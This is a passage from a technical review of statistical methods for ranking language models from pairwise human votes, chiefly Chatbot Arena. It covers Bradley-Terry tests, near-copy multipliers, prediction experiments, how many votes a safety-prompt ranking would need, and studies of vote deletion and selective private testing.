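A random split assumes that the first half of the votes contains no hidden information about who won in the second. Adaptive pairing can break that assumption, because if a platform uses earlier results to decide which models to pair next, the pairings in one half partly reflect the outcomes in the other. Arena's pairings were not random with respect to strength, since Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' ratings.

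They therefore ran another version in which each vote's feature consists of the two models' running Elo ratings just before that vote, so it uses only earlier votes. Λ was 872 with a small Elo step (a K of about 1.7 on Arena's scale) and 819 with a larger one (a K of about 14). Both values are far larger than chance could produce.

However, running ratings change over time, so this version of the test also detects changes in the models' scores. Suppose a developer quietly changes a hosted model in June and voters like it less. Its recent rating will predict July's votes better than a single score for the whole period, even if Bradley-Terry holds in every week. The test rejects Bradley-Terry with fixed scores, but it can't show whether the formula is wrong or the scores changed.

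### Near-copies

Bakshi and colleagues looked for votes between similar language models that were more lopsided than the models' scores imply. Choice theorists predicted this kind of error long before chatbots existed. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares only the details that differ, so the slightly better recording wins most of the time. When the choice is between that piece and a different kind of music, taste matters more and people split more evenly. Language models come in families of near-copies, so the same pattern should appear in votes within a family.

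To test this they added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

log-odds of A beating B = k × (score of A − score of B)

The multiplier k is 1 for pairs of unrelated models. Pairs of related models share one k if they are versions of the same model (such as GPT-4 from March and from June 2023), another if they are different sizes within a generation, and a third if they are different generations from the same lab. The researchers used public names and documentation to assign every pair to one of these groups before using any votes. They needed this outside information because votes alone can't separate the scores from a free multiplier for every pair.

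The main data are 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties, and model pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, left 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes. These include 17 pairs of versions of the same model, 49 pairs of sizes of the same model, and 119 pairs of models from the same lab. A later and much smaller release covers votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025. The table gives the multipliers, with 95% intervals where available.

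| | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties dropped | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Both releases pooled | 1.35 (1.12–1.62) | 1.25 (1.17–1.34) | 1.12 (1.07–1.17) |
| 2023–24, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, ties as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

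A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. On the 2023–24 votes, Λ was 177.6 for three added parameters. Allowing for votes that vary more than independent coin flips reduces it to 104, which is still far larger than chance would explain.

The 2025 release has a thirteenth of the decisive votes, and its intervals reach or nearly reach 1. A looser cut-off of 30 votes per pair gives similar multipliers, which jointly differ from 1 (p = 0.004). It's reasonable to read these results as weak support for the earlier result, though they couldn't have established the effect on their own.

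For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The gap between the two models is 105 Arena points based on the direct votes and 73 based on the indirect ones. With that many direct votes, chance moves the observed share by only about half a percentage point, so the difference between the two percentages is real.

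Timing could have produced the same pattern, because Arena samples a new model heavily after launch, often against its predecessor. Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for each week, and the multipliers barely changed (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13). Leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the version multiplier to 1.64. Unrelated models that happened to launch within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, as expected if launch timing has no effect.

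It is less certain why near-copies behave this way. One possible explanation is that a voter's opinion of each answer is the model's score plus some noise, and related models share part of that noise, which cancels when the voter compares them. The multiplier of 1.37 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.47 between versions, assuming that unrelated models have none. Similar wording and formatting also predict lopsided votes better than similar meaning does. But related models may just be good and bad at the same kinds of prompt, which would produce some of the effect even if no voter compared details. Arena collects one vote per conversation, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

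### Ties

Voters also called ties more often between near-copies, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of the votes between near-copies, which is why the table includes the last two rows.

The third-outcome row uses Davidson's model. Let d be the difference between the two scores, multiplied by k where there is one. The chances of A winning, B winning and a tie are in the proportions

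e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

where ν sets how readily the pair ties. Two equal models with ν = 1 get a third each. If A's odds against B rise to 4 to 1, the proportions become 2 : 0.5 : 1, so A wins 57% of votes, B wins 14% and 29% are ties. A separate ν for relatives allows them to tie more and still have more lopsided decisive votes, and Bakshi and colleagues found both. The version multiplier depends heavily on the treatment of ties, and the size multiplier much less, except under Arena's own half-a-win rule, which shrinks all three.

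A single tie parameter ν for every pair fits Arena votes poorly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports errors above 10% on tie outcomes for both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's, in which a voter calls a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. Letting the tie parameter vary by pair, as a sum of contributions from the two models, cut these errors by two orders of magnitude, with comparable gains for wins and losses. Tie rates would plausibly differ between pairs on dangerous prompts in particular, because two cautious models will often both refuse and tie, while a cautious model and a permissive one will give clearly different answers.

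Ameli and colleagues also let models' performances be correlated. They calculate the log-odds by dividing the difference between two models' scores by the spread of that difference, which is small when the models' performances rise and fall together. A smaller spread makes the votes more decisive, which is another form of the near-copy effect, but they estimate the correlations from the votes, without labels for which models are related.

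A 2026 paper by Xing, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives each pair of models its own multiplier. According to Bakshi and colleagues, it too finds that Arena votes don't fit the assumption of one score per model. The paper starts from the idea that voters have limited attention, which predicts less decisive votes between models that are hard to tell apart, but votes between near-copies are more decisive.

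### How large the errors are

With more than a million votes, a test will detect departures too small for anyone to care about. The statistic itself shows how small. Near a 50-50 match, getting a win rate wrong by d adds about 2d² to the log loss of each vote. Over n votes, a feature that corrects errors of typical size d should therefore produce a Λ of about

4 × n × d²

The second half of the Arena data had some 747,000 votes, so Tang and colleagues' figure of 73.1 corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point. If the printed p-value is the correct one, the error is a quarter of a point. Even the statistic of 872 for running ratings comes to only 1.2 points, assuming that test used all the votes. (These are errors that the added features can correct. There may be others.)

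Predictions of votes left out of the fit give the same impression. Bakshi and colleagues compared plain Bradley-Terry with several more flexible models, including one that can express cycles, one with Ameli and colleagues' correlations and one with a separate multiplier for each pair of language models. Plain Bradley-Terry, with ties as a third outcome, had a log loss of about 1.05 per vote. The flexible models lowered that by at most 0.0002, and they did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs withheld from the fit. Any cycles in the pooled votes are too weak, or too hard to learn, to improve predictions much.

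The correction for related models did better with only six extra parameters, but its gain was still 0.001 per vote, or about 0.1%, and nearly all of that came from predicting ties. For pairs of related models, plain scores put the log-odds about 9% too close to even. These pairs are typically about half a unit apart in log-odds, where a 10% correction moves the predicted win rate by about one percentage point. When the researchers applied the correction to the 2025 release without refitting it, the gain in head-to-head odds was too small to distinguish from zero.

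The correction hardly changes the leaderboard order, so a reader who needs only the order can ignore this error. On the 2023–24 votes, it moved scores by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. Ranks shifted by at most three places, and no two related models swapped order, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models.

A developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one can't ignore it so easily. Many safety questions are comparisons of this kind, such as whether an update made a model too cautious for users' taste. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models never got closer than about 2.5 points, however many votes there were.

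None of these figures can be applied to safety-related prompts. If only 3% of votes concern safety, the win rates within that 3% can be full of cycles while the pooled win rates look almost perfectly consistent. Departures from the Bradley-Terry model vary with the type of prompt. The multiplier for different sizes of the same language model was 1.09 on the hardest prompts and 1.51 on the easiest, against 1.26 overall.

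### How to test safety-related prompts

Bakshi and colleagues repeated their analysis on English, code, non-code, creative and technical prompts, and with prompts sorted into 20 topics. None of these subsets isolates safety, and neither does any other test described here. A test that isolates safety would be fairly straightforward to run, at least for Arena itself.

To select the safety-related subset, people would label each prompt from its text alone, without seeing the answers or the vote. Selecting conversations in which a model refused would bias the sample, because refusal is the behaviour under study. Requests that a model should decline need a separate label from harmless ones that sound alarming, since voters may favour refusals in the first group and penalise them in the second, and the two effects could cancel. The 1.8-million-vote log doesn't include prompts, so an outside researcher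 would have to use the smaller public releases. The 2025 release has 135,634 votes. If 3% of them concern unsafe requests, as in Arena's early moderation figures, and the release kept those conversations, the subset would have about 4,100 votes, of which perhaps 2,600 would be decisive.

**The alternative hypothesis.** With so few votes, u and v for every model would be far too many parameters. One coefficient is affordable, so the feature has to come from outside the votes. Let h be a model's score on ordinary prompts and r its refusal rate in a direct safety test. A suitable feature is

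h(A) × r(B) − h(B) × r(A)

The feature has the same form as the formula for cycles, but both of its numbers are fixed in advance. If voters trade helpfulness against caution at a constant rate, the Bradley-Terry scores account for both and the feature's coefficient is zero. A coefficient clearly different from zero would mean that no single score per model can describe votes on these prompts. The test requires models whose caution varies independently of their general quality. If every better model also refused less, in exact proportion, the scores would account for the feature too.

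Leaderboard readers may care more about a simpler hypothesis, that a model's overall score predicts its votes on the safety prompts. One could test this by fixing the scores from all other prompts, using them to predict the safety votes, and checking whether adding the difference in refusal rates improves the predictions. The overall scores could fail this test even if Bradley-Terry held perfectly within the safety subset.

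A test of one coefficient at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect when the expected gain in Λ is about 7.85. Setting 4 × n × d² equal to 7.85 and solving for n gives the number of decisive votes needed.

| Typical error in the win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 785 |
| 3 percentage points | 2,180 |
| 1 percentage point | 19,600 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 78,500 |

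The 2025 release could therefore reveal errors of about three points, provided that the errors vary with the chosen feature. The extra variability that Bakshi and colleagues measured in Arena votes would raise the number of votes needed by between 13% and 71%. Arena's own data could reveal errors of half a point, because on the same assumptions 3% of its 5.8 million votes would yield about 110,000 decisive ones.

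If the test finds no inconsistency, preferences on these prompts may still be inconsistent, because there may be too few votes to detect it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so a rejection is positive evidence that the models have a consistent order. Its test measures how strongly the votes count against a cycle in each trio of models, and rejects the assumption at the 5% level if the weakest result across all trios exceeds 4.23. In simulations, the rate of false rejections stayed close to 5% even in the hardest case.

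Toyoda's formula implies that if the better model in each pair wins 60% of votes, about 210 votes per pair give an 80% chance of confirming the order of three models. If the better model wins 55%, it takes about 840. More models require more votes per pair, because every trio has to pass the test. The test also assumes that all pairs have the same number of votes, which ordinary Arena traffic won't provide, so a researcher would have to pick a handful of models and collect votes for this purpose.

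To test the feature on held-out votes, the researcher would estimate its coefficient from earlier votes, then use that fixed value to predict later votes by different people on different prompts. The researcher would do the same for pairs of models left out of the fit. They should report the change in predicted win rates as well as the log loss, because correcting a three-point error in the win rate improves the log loss by only about 0.002 per vote. They should then repeat the analysis on many random sets of ordinary prompts, each with as many votes between the same pairs of models as the safety prompts have. If the feature improves predictions just as much on those sets, the error is not specific to safety.

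## Prediction experiments: forecasting votes and forecasting harm

Statistical tests on Arena's votes reject the Bradley-Terry model, but a wrong model can still forecast well. Tang and colleagues compared five rating methods by how well they predicted the next result in a long series of games. They used seven datasets from games and sports, plus the 1.49 million Arena votes, treating each language model as a player and each vote as a game. Each method gave a probability for each result in advance, then updated its ratings. They scored the methods by average log loss over the whole series.

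### Five methods, eight datasets

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill all give each player one main score. Glicko adds a measure of how uncertain that score is, so a newcomer's score moves faster than a veteran's. TrueSkill does the same, but uses a bell curve instead of the logistic formula to turn score gaps into win probabilities.

Elo2k gives each player two lists of four numbers in place of a score. It uses the formula for cycles from the earlier test, summed over the four positions. The last method, Pairwise, has no ratings at all and uses only the two players' record against each other:

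predicted win rate of A against B = (5 + A's wins over B) / (10 + games between A and B)

Two players who have never met get 50%, however different their records against everyone else.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
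| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

A method with one main score came first everywhere except Hearthstone, an online card game. Plain Elo was not always the winner, since it lost to Elo2k in chess and Go. The figures slightly overstate how well all five methods perform, because Tang and colleagues tuned each method on the same data they used to score it.

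### Why simple methods win when games are scarce

Tang and colleagues explain these results by splitting the loss into two parts:

total loss = misspecification error + regret

The misspecification error is the loss a method would have had with the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight. Regret is the extra loss from learning the parameters along the way. More parameters can reduce the misspecification error, but they take more games to learn. The tennis data have 7,245 players and 26 million possible pairs, but only 190,230 games, or one for every 138 pairs. Pairwise had almost no data to learn from, and its loss of 0.682 was close to the 0.693 expected from guessing.

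For Elo there is a proven limit on the regret. Each Elo update is a step of online gradient descent, meaning that it moves the scores in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the game just played. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), so a standard theorem applies to a series of T games:

average regret ≤ (3/2) × G × D / √T

G is the steepest possible slope of the loss on one game, and D is the greatest possible distance between two sets of scores. A single game affects two scores, each with a slope of at most 1, so G is at most √2. The raw scores stayed between −5 and 5 in the experiments, which makes D equal to 10√N for N players. The bound becomes

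average regret ≤ 21.2 × √(N/T)

Quadrupling the number of games per player therefore halves the bound. The bound holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the players improve or decline, and the matchmaking is uneven. For the Arena data it comes to 0.197, about six times Elo's entire advantage over guessing, so the number itself is nearly useless. The bound is useful for showing how regret falls as games accumulate. No general guarantee of this kind exists for Elo2k, because its loss isn't convex.

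Simulations supported the explanation. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games among 1,000 players, and another 100,000 among 100 players, with random opponents. The players had a consistent ranking, but their win rates did not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. In one version, the better player won 60% of the time however far apart the two were ranked. Elo did well with 1,000 players, who had about 200 games each. With 100 players and 2,000 games each, the more complex methods could do better than Elo if their misspecification error was lower. When the players' strengths drifted and they met only opponents of similar rank, Elo still predicted reasonably well, but Elo2k got much worse.

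On the real datasets, the complex methods typically had high regret when there were fewer than about 2,000 games per player. Every dataset in the table except Hearthstone and Arena has far fewer than that.

### Why scarcity doesn't explain the Arena result

Sparse data doesn't explain why Elo-type scores work on Arena, because the Arena log isn't sparse overall. Each model has about 23,157 comparisons, more than a hundred times the average number of games per Scrabble player. Elo2k therefore had plenty of votes to learn from, but it brought no improvement.

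Tang and colleagues found that even with hindsight, the best Elo2k fit to the Arena votes was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit. The two methods have nearly the same misspecification error, so more data wouldn't make one clearly better. This agrees with the test by Bakshi and colleagues, in which flexible models gained at most 0.0002 per vote. The Arena result is decent evidence that one score per model captures most of the information in the pooled votes about which model beats which.

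The five methods predict votes only slightly better than guessing, with losses from 0.6602 to 0.6619, against 0.693 for guessing. A forecaster would get about the same loss if one answer in every pair had a 63% chance of winning and the forecaster always knew which one. All five methods use only the identities of the two models and ignore the prompt, so they can't account for a model being good at maths but bad at poetry, or helpful with recipes but reluctant about drugs.

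### From good forecasts to the right order

A leaderboard must get the order right, which is a different task from forecasting. In their simulations, Tang and colleagues measured ordering error as the share of pairs in which a method favoured the wrong player. This error closely tracked the prediction loss, so the methods that forecast best usually also ordered pairs best.

The link between forecast loss and ranking errors doesn't always hold. A forecaster who gave the better model a 50.1% chance in every pair would make no ranking errors but have almost the same loss as someone guessing. The opposite happened in the earlier five-player example, where the forecasts were perfect for every game played but the order was wrong. The simulations drew opponents at random, which prevents that second kind of failure.

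Scores near the top of a leaderboard are often too close to establish an order. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) analyses Arena's public release of about 140,000 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first, but the models in second to seventh place could each rank anywhere from second to seventh or eighth. Their scores span 13 points, and most of the scores have intervals of about 7 points either way.

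### How many votes a safety ranking would need

Votes on safety-related prompts are much scarcer than Arena's totals suggest. Suppose two models are 50 points apart on such prompts. The raw gap is 50/173.7 = 0.288, which gives the better-liked model a win rate of 57.1%. With n decided votes between them, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

1 / √(n × 0.571 × 0.429)

For a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, the gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives

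n = 1.96² / (0.245 × 0.288²) ≈ 190

If 3% of prompts are relevant, the two models need about 6,300 decided head-to-head votes in total (190/0.03). An average pair on Arena has about 100, by the earlier estimate.

This calculation assumes independent votes and uses only direct comparisons between the two models. The 3% is the share of requests that the moderation tool flagged for LMSYS in the platform's first months, and the share may well be different today. It also leaves out some safety-relevant requests, since a moderation tool can miss a politely worded request for something dangerous. If the relevant share were 5%, the total would fall to 3,800.

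In other respects, 6,300 is too low. That figure is based on an observed gap of exactly 50 points, but chance will make the observed gap smaller about half the time. Detecting the gap with 80% probability requires about 390 decided votes, or about 13,000 votes in all. If 35% of votes are ties, as they were between unrelated models in Bakshi and colleagues' data, the total rises to about 20,000.

Votes from matchups with other models can help a great deal in comparing two models, but only if the Bradley-Terry model holds on safety-related prompts. In that case, with evenly mixed opponents, each model would need about 380 decided safety votes across all opponents to resolve a 50-point gap. The average model among Arena's 339 has some 34,000 votes. If 3% of those concerned safety, there would be about 1,000 safety votes per model, of which perhaps 670 would be decided. So Arena itself might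 be able to produce a usable ranking of voter preferences on such prompts if it kept the flagged conversations.

A new model, however, would have only about 20 decided safety votes at the 1,000-vote minimum for listing, which would give it an interval of some 150 points either way. Outside researchers working from the 140,000-vote release would also get imprecise ratings. Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the reduction in votes, so using only 3% of the release would make them 5.8 times wider. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro would grow from 6.4 points either way to 37, and its 44-point lead over the second-placed model would no longer be clear because the two models' intervals would overlap.

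The sparsity result does apply here. In the log that Tang and colleagues used, 3% of the 23,157 comparisons per model is about 695, well below the 2,000 or so at which complex methods start to do well. If someone ran the five methods on safety-related votes alone, the one-score methods might do best just because the others had too little data. That result wouldn't show that one score per model describes those votes correctly.

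### Why accurate forecasts can still rank harm wrongly

A ranking's accuracy at predicting new votes is limited evidence of how safe the models are, because it measures agreement with voters, averaged over mostly ordinary prompts. The argument for using it this way is that a ranking which predicts votes well must have captured something real about the models, probably including their safety.

Testing the scores on new votes from the same mix of prompts would not reveal whether voters' preference reverses on dangerous prompts, because the test averages over all prompts. For example, the scores might predict that model A beats model B in 64% of votes. A might win 64% of the time on every kind of prompt, or it might win 65.05% on the ordinary 97% of prompts and only 30% on the dangerous 3%. A wins 64% overall in both cases, and the log loss is 0.653 in both, because a forecast that never changes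 with the prompt gets the same loss for the same total number of wins, wherever those wins occur.

Such differences between prompt types occur in real votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compares models' overall ranks in arena data with their ranks in each category. None of the eight Claude models in its data makes the overall top 20, but three reach the top five for data processing and analysis, a rare kind of prompt on the platform. In experiments reported in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding up to 10,000 prompts of a chosen type, about a tenth of all battles, raised some models by as many as 15 places. One version of Reka Core climbed from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian.

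Even a ranking built only from dangerous prompts could get harm wrong. Let A give harmful answers at rate h and B at a higher rate k. When exactly one answer is harmful, voters pick the safe one with probability s. When both are safe or both are harmful, which happens on a share m of prompts, A wins with probability g. Then

A's win rate − ½ = (k − h) × (s − ½) + m × (g − ½)

The first term is the effect of the difference in harm, and the second is the effect of everything else voters like.

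Suppose A gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and B to 10%, independently, and voters always choose the safe answer when only one is harmful. The first term, A's gain from being safer, is 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. On 88.4% of prompts, the answers are either both safe or both harmful. If B wins 55% of those votes because its style is more pleasant, the second term is 0.884 × (−0.05) = −0.044. A therefore wins 49.6% of all votes and ranks below B, although B is harmful five times as often. In an overall ranking where only 3% of prompts are dangerous, A's safety advantage would be worth less than one point.

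*Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's model of the same name, describes a pairwise safety test in which a panel of language-model judges compared answers to unsafe requests. The model clearly beat all its competitors in these comparisons, but it came third among large models by share of safe answers, at 70.4%. The report explains that when both answers were safe, the judges chose the better one. This helped Command A because rivals such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave non-specific refusals.

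The formula also shows what it would take for a ranking by votes to match a ranking by harm. Voters would have to prefer the safe answer more often than not, which is doubtful when that answer is a refusal, since arena voters tend to penalize refusals. When two answers are alike in harm, the votes would have to split evenly or count as ties. The prompts would have to resemble those of people who might actually misuse the models. The harmful answers would also have to be about equally severe, because the formula counts them without weighting them by severity. If all these conditions held and there were enough votes, the two rankings would match, but the votes still wouldn't give any model's harm rate.

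Transfer could also succeed just because the best-liked developers spend the most on safety, but only a comparison with labelled answers could show that.

### Rankings for one kind of prompt

Letting the scores depend on the prompt could remedy the averaging problem. The obvious way is to fit a separate leaderboard to each category, but this takes a lot of votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable ranking for one category needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. SQL database queries make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so a ranking for them would take around a million votes in total. A ranking for safety-related prompts, at 3%, would take 100,000 to 170,000.

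Their alternative is a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each chatbot on that prompt. They took an existing model, replaced the part that produces text with a layer that outputs one number per chatbot, and trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 chatbots. Training minimises the log loss, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If the output were the same for every prompt, the method would produce the ordinary leaderboard.

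They tested it on 41,507 votes left out of training. The best version's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times the ordinary leaderboard's improvement over guessing. This puts the near-tie between the five earlier methods in a different light. Extra parameters for each model were of little use on pooled votes, but information about the prompt was very useful. Much of what looked like noise in the votes was variation between prompts. (Ties depend on the prompt too, so some of the gain may come from predicting them.)

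The method can also produce a leaderboard for a set of prompts without collecting new votes. It predicts the win rates for each prompt, averages them, and fits one set of scores to the averages. For maths and for Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the leaderboard based on real votes in that category. One could do the same with 250 dangerous requests. If the 3% share held, the predictions would be based on roughly 45,000 relevant training votes, which is few for 130 chatbots but might be enough.

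However, Frick and colleagues report no results on refusals or harmful prompts, and better forecasts wouldn't fix the problem that voters aren't judging harm. They might make it worse. The researchers built a router, a program that passes each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 it reached first place on Arena with a score of 1389, 25 points above the best single model available to it. If voters prefer help to refusal on a dangerous prompt, a perfect router would send it to the chatbot most likely to help.

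One version of the method does make use of "both are bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero and sets

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Two chatbots with scores of 0 get this verdict a third of the time, and two with scores of 2 get it about 6% of the time. The scores therefore have a fixed zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack. But the zero represents an answer that voters consider bad. On a dangerous prompt, that could be a refusal as easily as a harmful answer, so the scale measures voter satisfaction and its zero can't serve as a safety threshold.

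*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) uses a simpler approach, in which each model's score varies linearly with measured features of the prompt, such as its length or topic. It then computes confidence sets for the models' ranks at any given value of those features, which makes the uncertainty easier to see. In an example with five models from a dataset of about 55,000 votes, the estimated order changed as prompts got longer. The confidence sets also widened, until the data no longer supported any order among several of the models. The confidence sets for dangerous requests would probably be wide too, because there are so few of them.

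Even "dangerous requests" may be too broad a category for predicting a model's behaviour. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often 19 models refuse biological research prompts, including eight kinds of protein-design task. Three recent Claude models refused 47–48% of the requests for bioinformatics scripts, but 70–100% of those in several categories closer to designing proteins. Across the models, the overall refusal rate was a poor guide to the rate for any one kind of task. If an average of labelled refusals within one field of biology predicts individual tasks so poorly, an average of votes across all dangerous topics is unlikely to predict how a model will respond to any particular topic.

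Frick and colleagues ran an experiment that could serve as a template for testing whether choices learned from votes also reduce harm. They tested their router, which learned from votes how to choose among chatbots, on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers, so its score did not depend on votes. The router scored 59.3, and the best single chatbot scored 59.2. A safety version would give the router a direct safety test and compare its rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal with those of each chatbot it can choose from.

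## Studies that remove, select or distort votes

The statistical tests and prediction experiments took the recorded votes as given, but a leaderboard's order also depends on which votes exist and which ones the platform counts. To measure how little it takes to change that order, researchers have deleted votes from public data, entered the same model twice, and added votes that don't reflect anyone's honest opinion.

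### Deleting the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top ranks. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so they used an approximation. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, then calculated for each vote how much the gap between two models would change if that vote counted slightly less. They deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the scores to check whether the order changed. This check confirms any flip they report, but the method can miss flips, for instance when several votes have little effect individually but a large effect together.

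A simplified version of the calculation shows which votes matter most. If the other models' scores stay fixed, deleting one vote changes a model's raw score by about

(predicted win rate − result) / sum of p × (1 − p) over all the model's votes

Here p is the model's predicted win rate in each vote, and the result is 1 or 0, as in the Elo rule. The most influential votes are therefore upsets. For example, if a model has 5,000 votes and the sum is 1,000, deleting a loss to an opponent it is predicted to beat 95% of the time raises its score by 0.95/1,000, or 0.17 points on Arena's scale. Deleting a win against the same opponent lowers its score by less than 0.01 points.

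Deleting two votes from Chatbot Arena's release of 57,477 human votes was enough to change the leader. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to two much weaker models, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two originally led, but GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second, since deleting a model's losses can only help it.) When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it favoured GPT-4-0125-preview's both times.

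The table shows how many deletions changed first place on each platform. In the last column, which uses confidence intervals, a model is tied for first if no other model's interval lies entirely above its own. First place counts as changed there when any model joins or leaves the tied group.

| Dataset | Judge | Deletions that swap first and second | Deletions that change the group tied for first |
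|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 (0.016%) | – |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 (0.018%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) | unclear |
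| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 (2.2%) | – |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

(The entry marked "unclear" is one where the paper's count and percentage disagree.)

MT-bench has 80 fixed questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions made its ranking more stable. But MT-bench compares only six models, so wider gaps between them could explain the stability equally well. The basketball data support this second explanation, because the top rank there is fragile even though no one's taste decides a game. Gaps also mattered on Chatbot Arena. It took 38 deletions to displace the leader when the researchers left out the second-placed model, and 63 when they left out the second to fifth.

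### Why confidence intervals miss this

Two votes chosen at random from the 57,477 would be the two most influential ones about once in 1.65 billion tries. When Huang and colleagues randomly deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% deleted, it stayed first in 97% of trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in every trial with 1% deleted.

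Arena's bootstrap intervals measure random variation in the votes. Each round redraws the votes at random, so some changes help a model, others hurt it, and they mostly cancel. The worst-case search picks only votes that push in the same direction. A model can therefore be clearly ahead by its confidence interval even if its lead depends on a few votes. The intervals also assume that votes are independent draws from one population, although the same person may cast many of them.

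The two-vote result involved two GPT-4 versions that were practically level, since by the simplified calculation, deleting two big upsets moves a model with 5,000 votes by only a third of a point. Their intervals would have shown a tie. The 29-vote result is stronger evidence because it allows for the intervals, though under any strict cut-off, a few deletions can change the result when two intervals barely touch. On Webdev Arena, where the intervals identified a single leader, it took 160 deletions to end that model's sole lead.

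Worst-case deletion shows how small a systematic distortion can be and still change the order of a ranking. A bot or an unusual group of users would need to supply only a few votes that all shift the ranking in the same direction. The method can't give the probability that a ranking is wrong.

### Choosing the best of many private tests

A developer can also influence its score before releasing a model by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million battles and 243 public models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, as the paper discloses. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified these by asking the anonymous models who had made them, a method that can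 misidentify the developer.

They reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because the best of 20 variants can't score lower on average than the best of 10. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

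A rough calculation reproduces Arena's figure. If all 50 variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes, 35% of them ties, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. On average, the highest of the 50 scores is 2.25 standard errors above the true value, a gain of about 11 points. Arena's estimate therefore seems to include only the gain from luck. If the test votes still count toward the score, 2,000 new votes would reduce the gain to about 6.6 points, and 30,000 would reduce it to one point.

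If the variants really differ, the rest of the gain is permanent, because the developer has found the variant that voters like most. Arena regards this as a benefit of testing, but it could help or harm safety. If two variants differ mainly in how often they refuse, the developer will pick the one whose refusal rate voters prefer.

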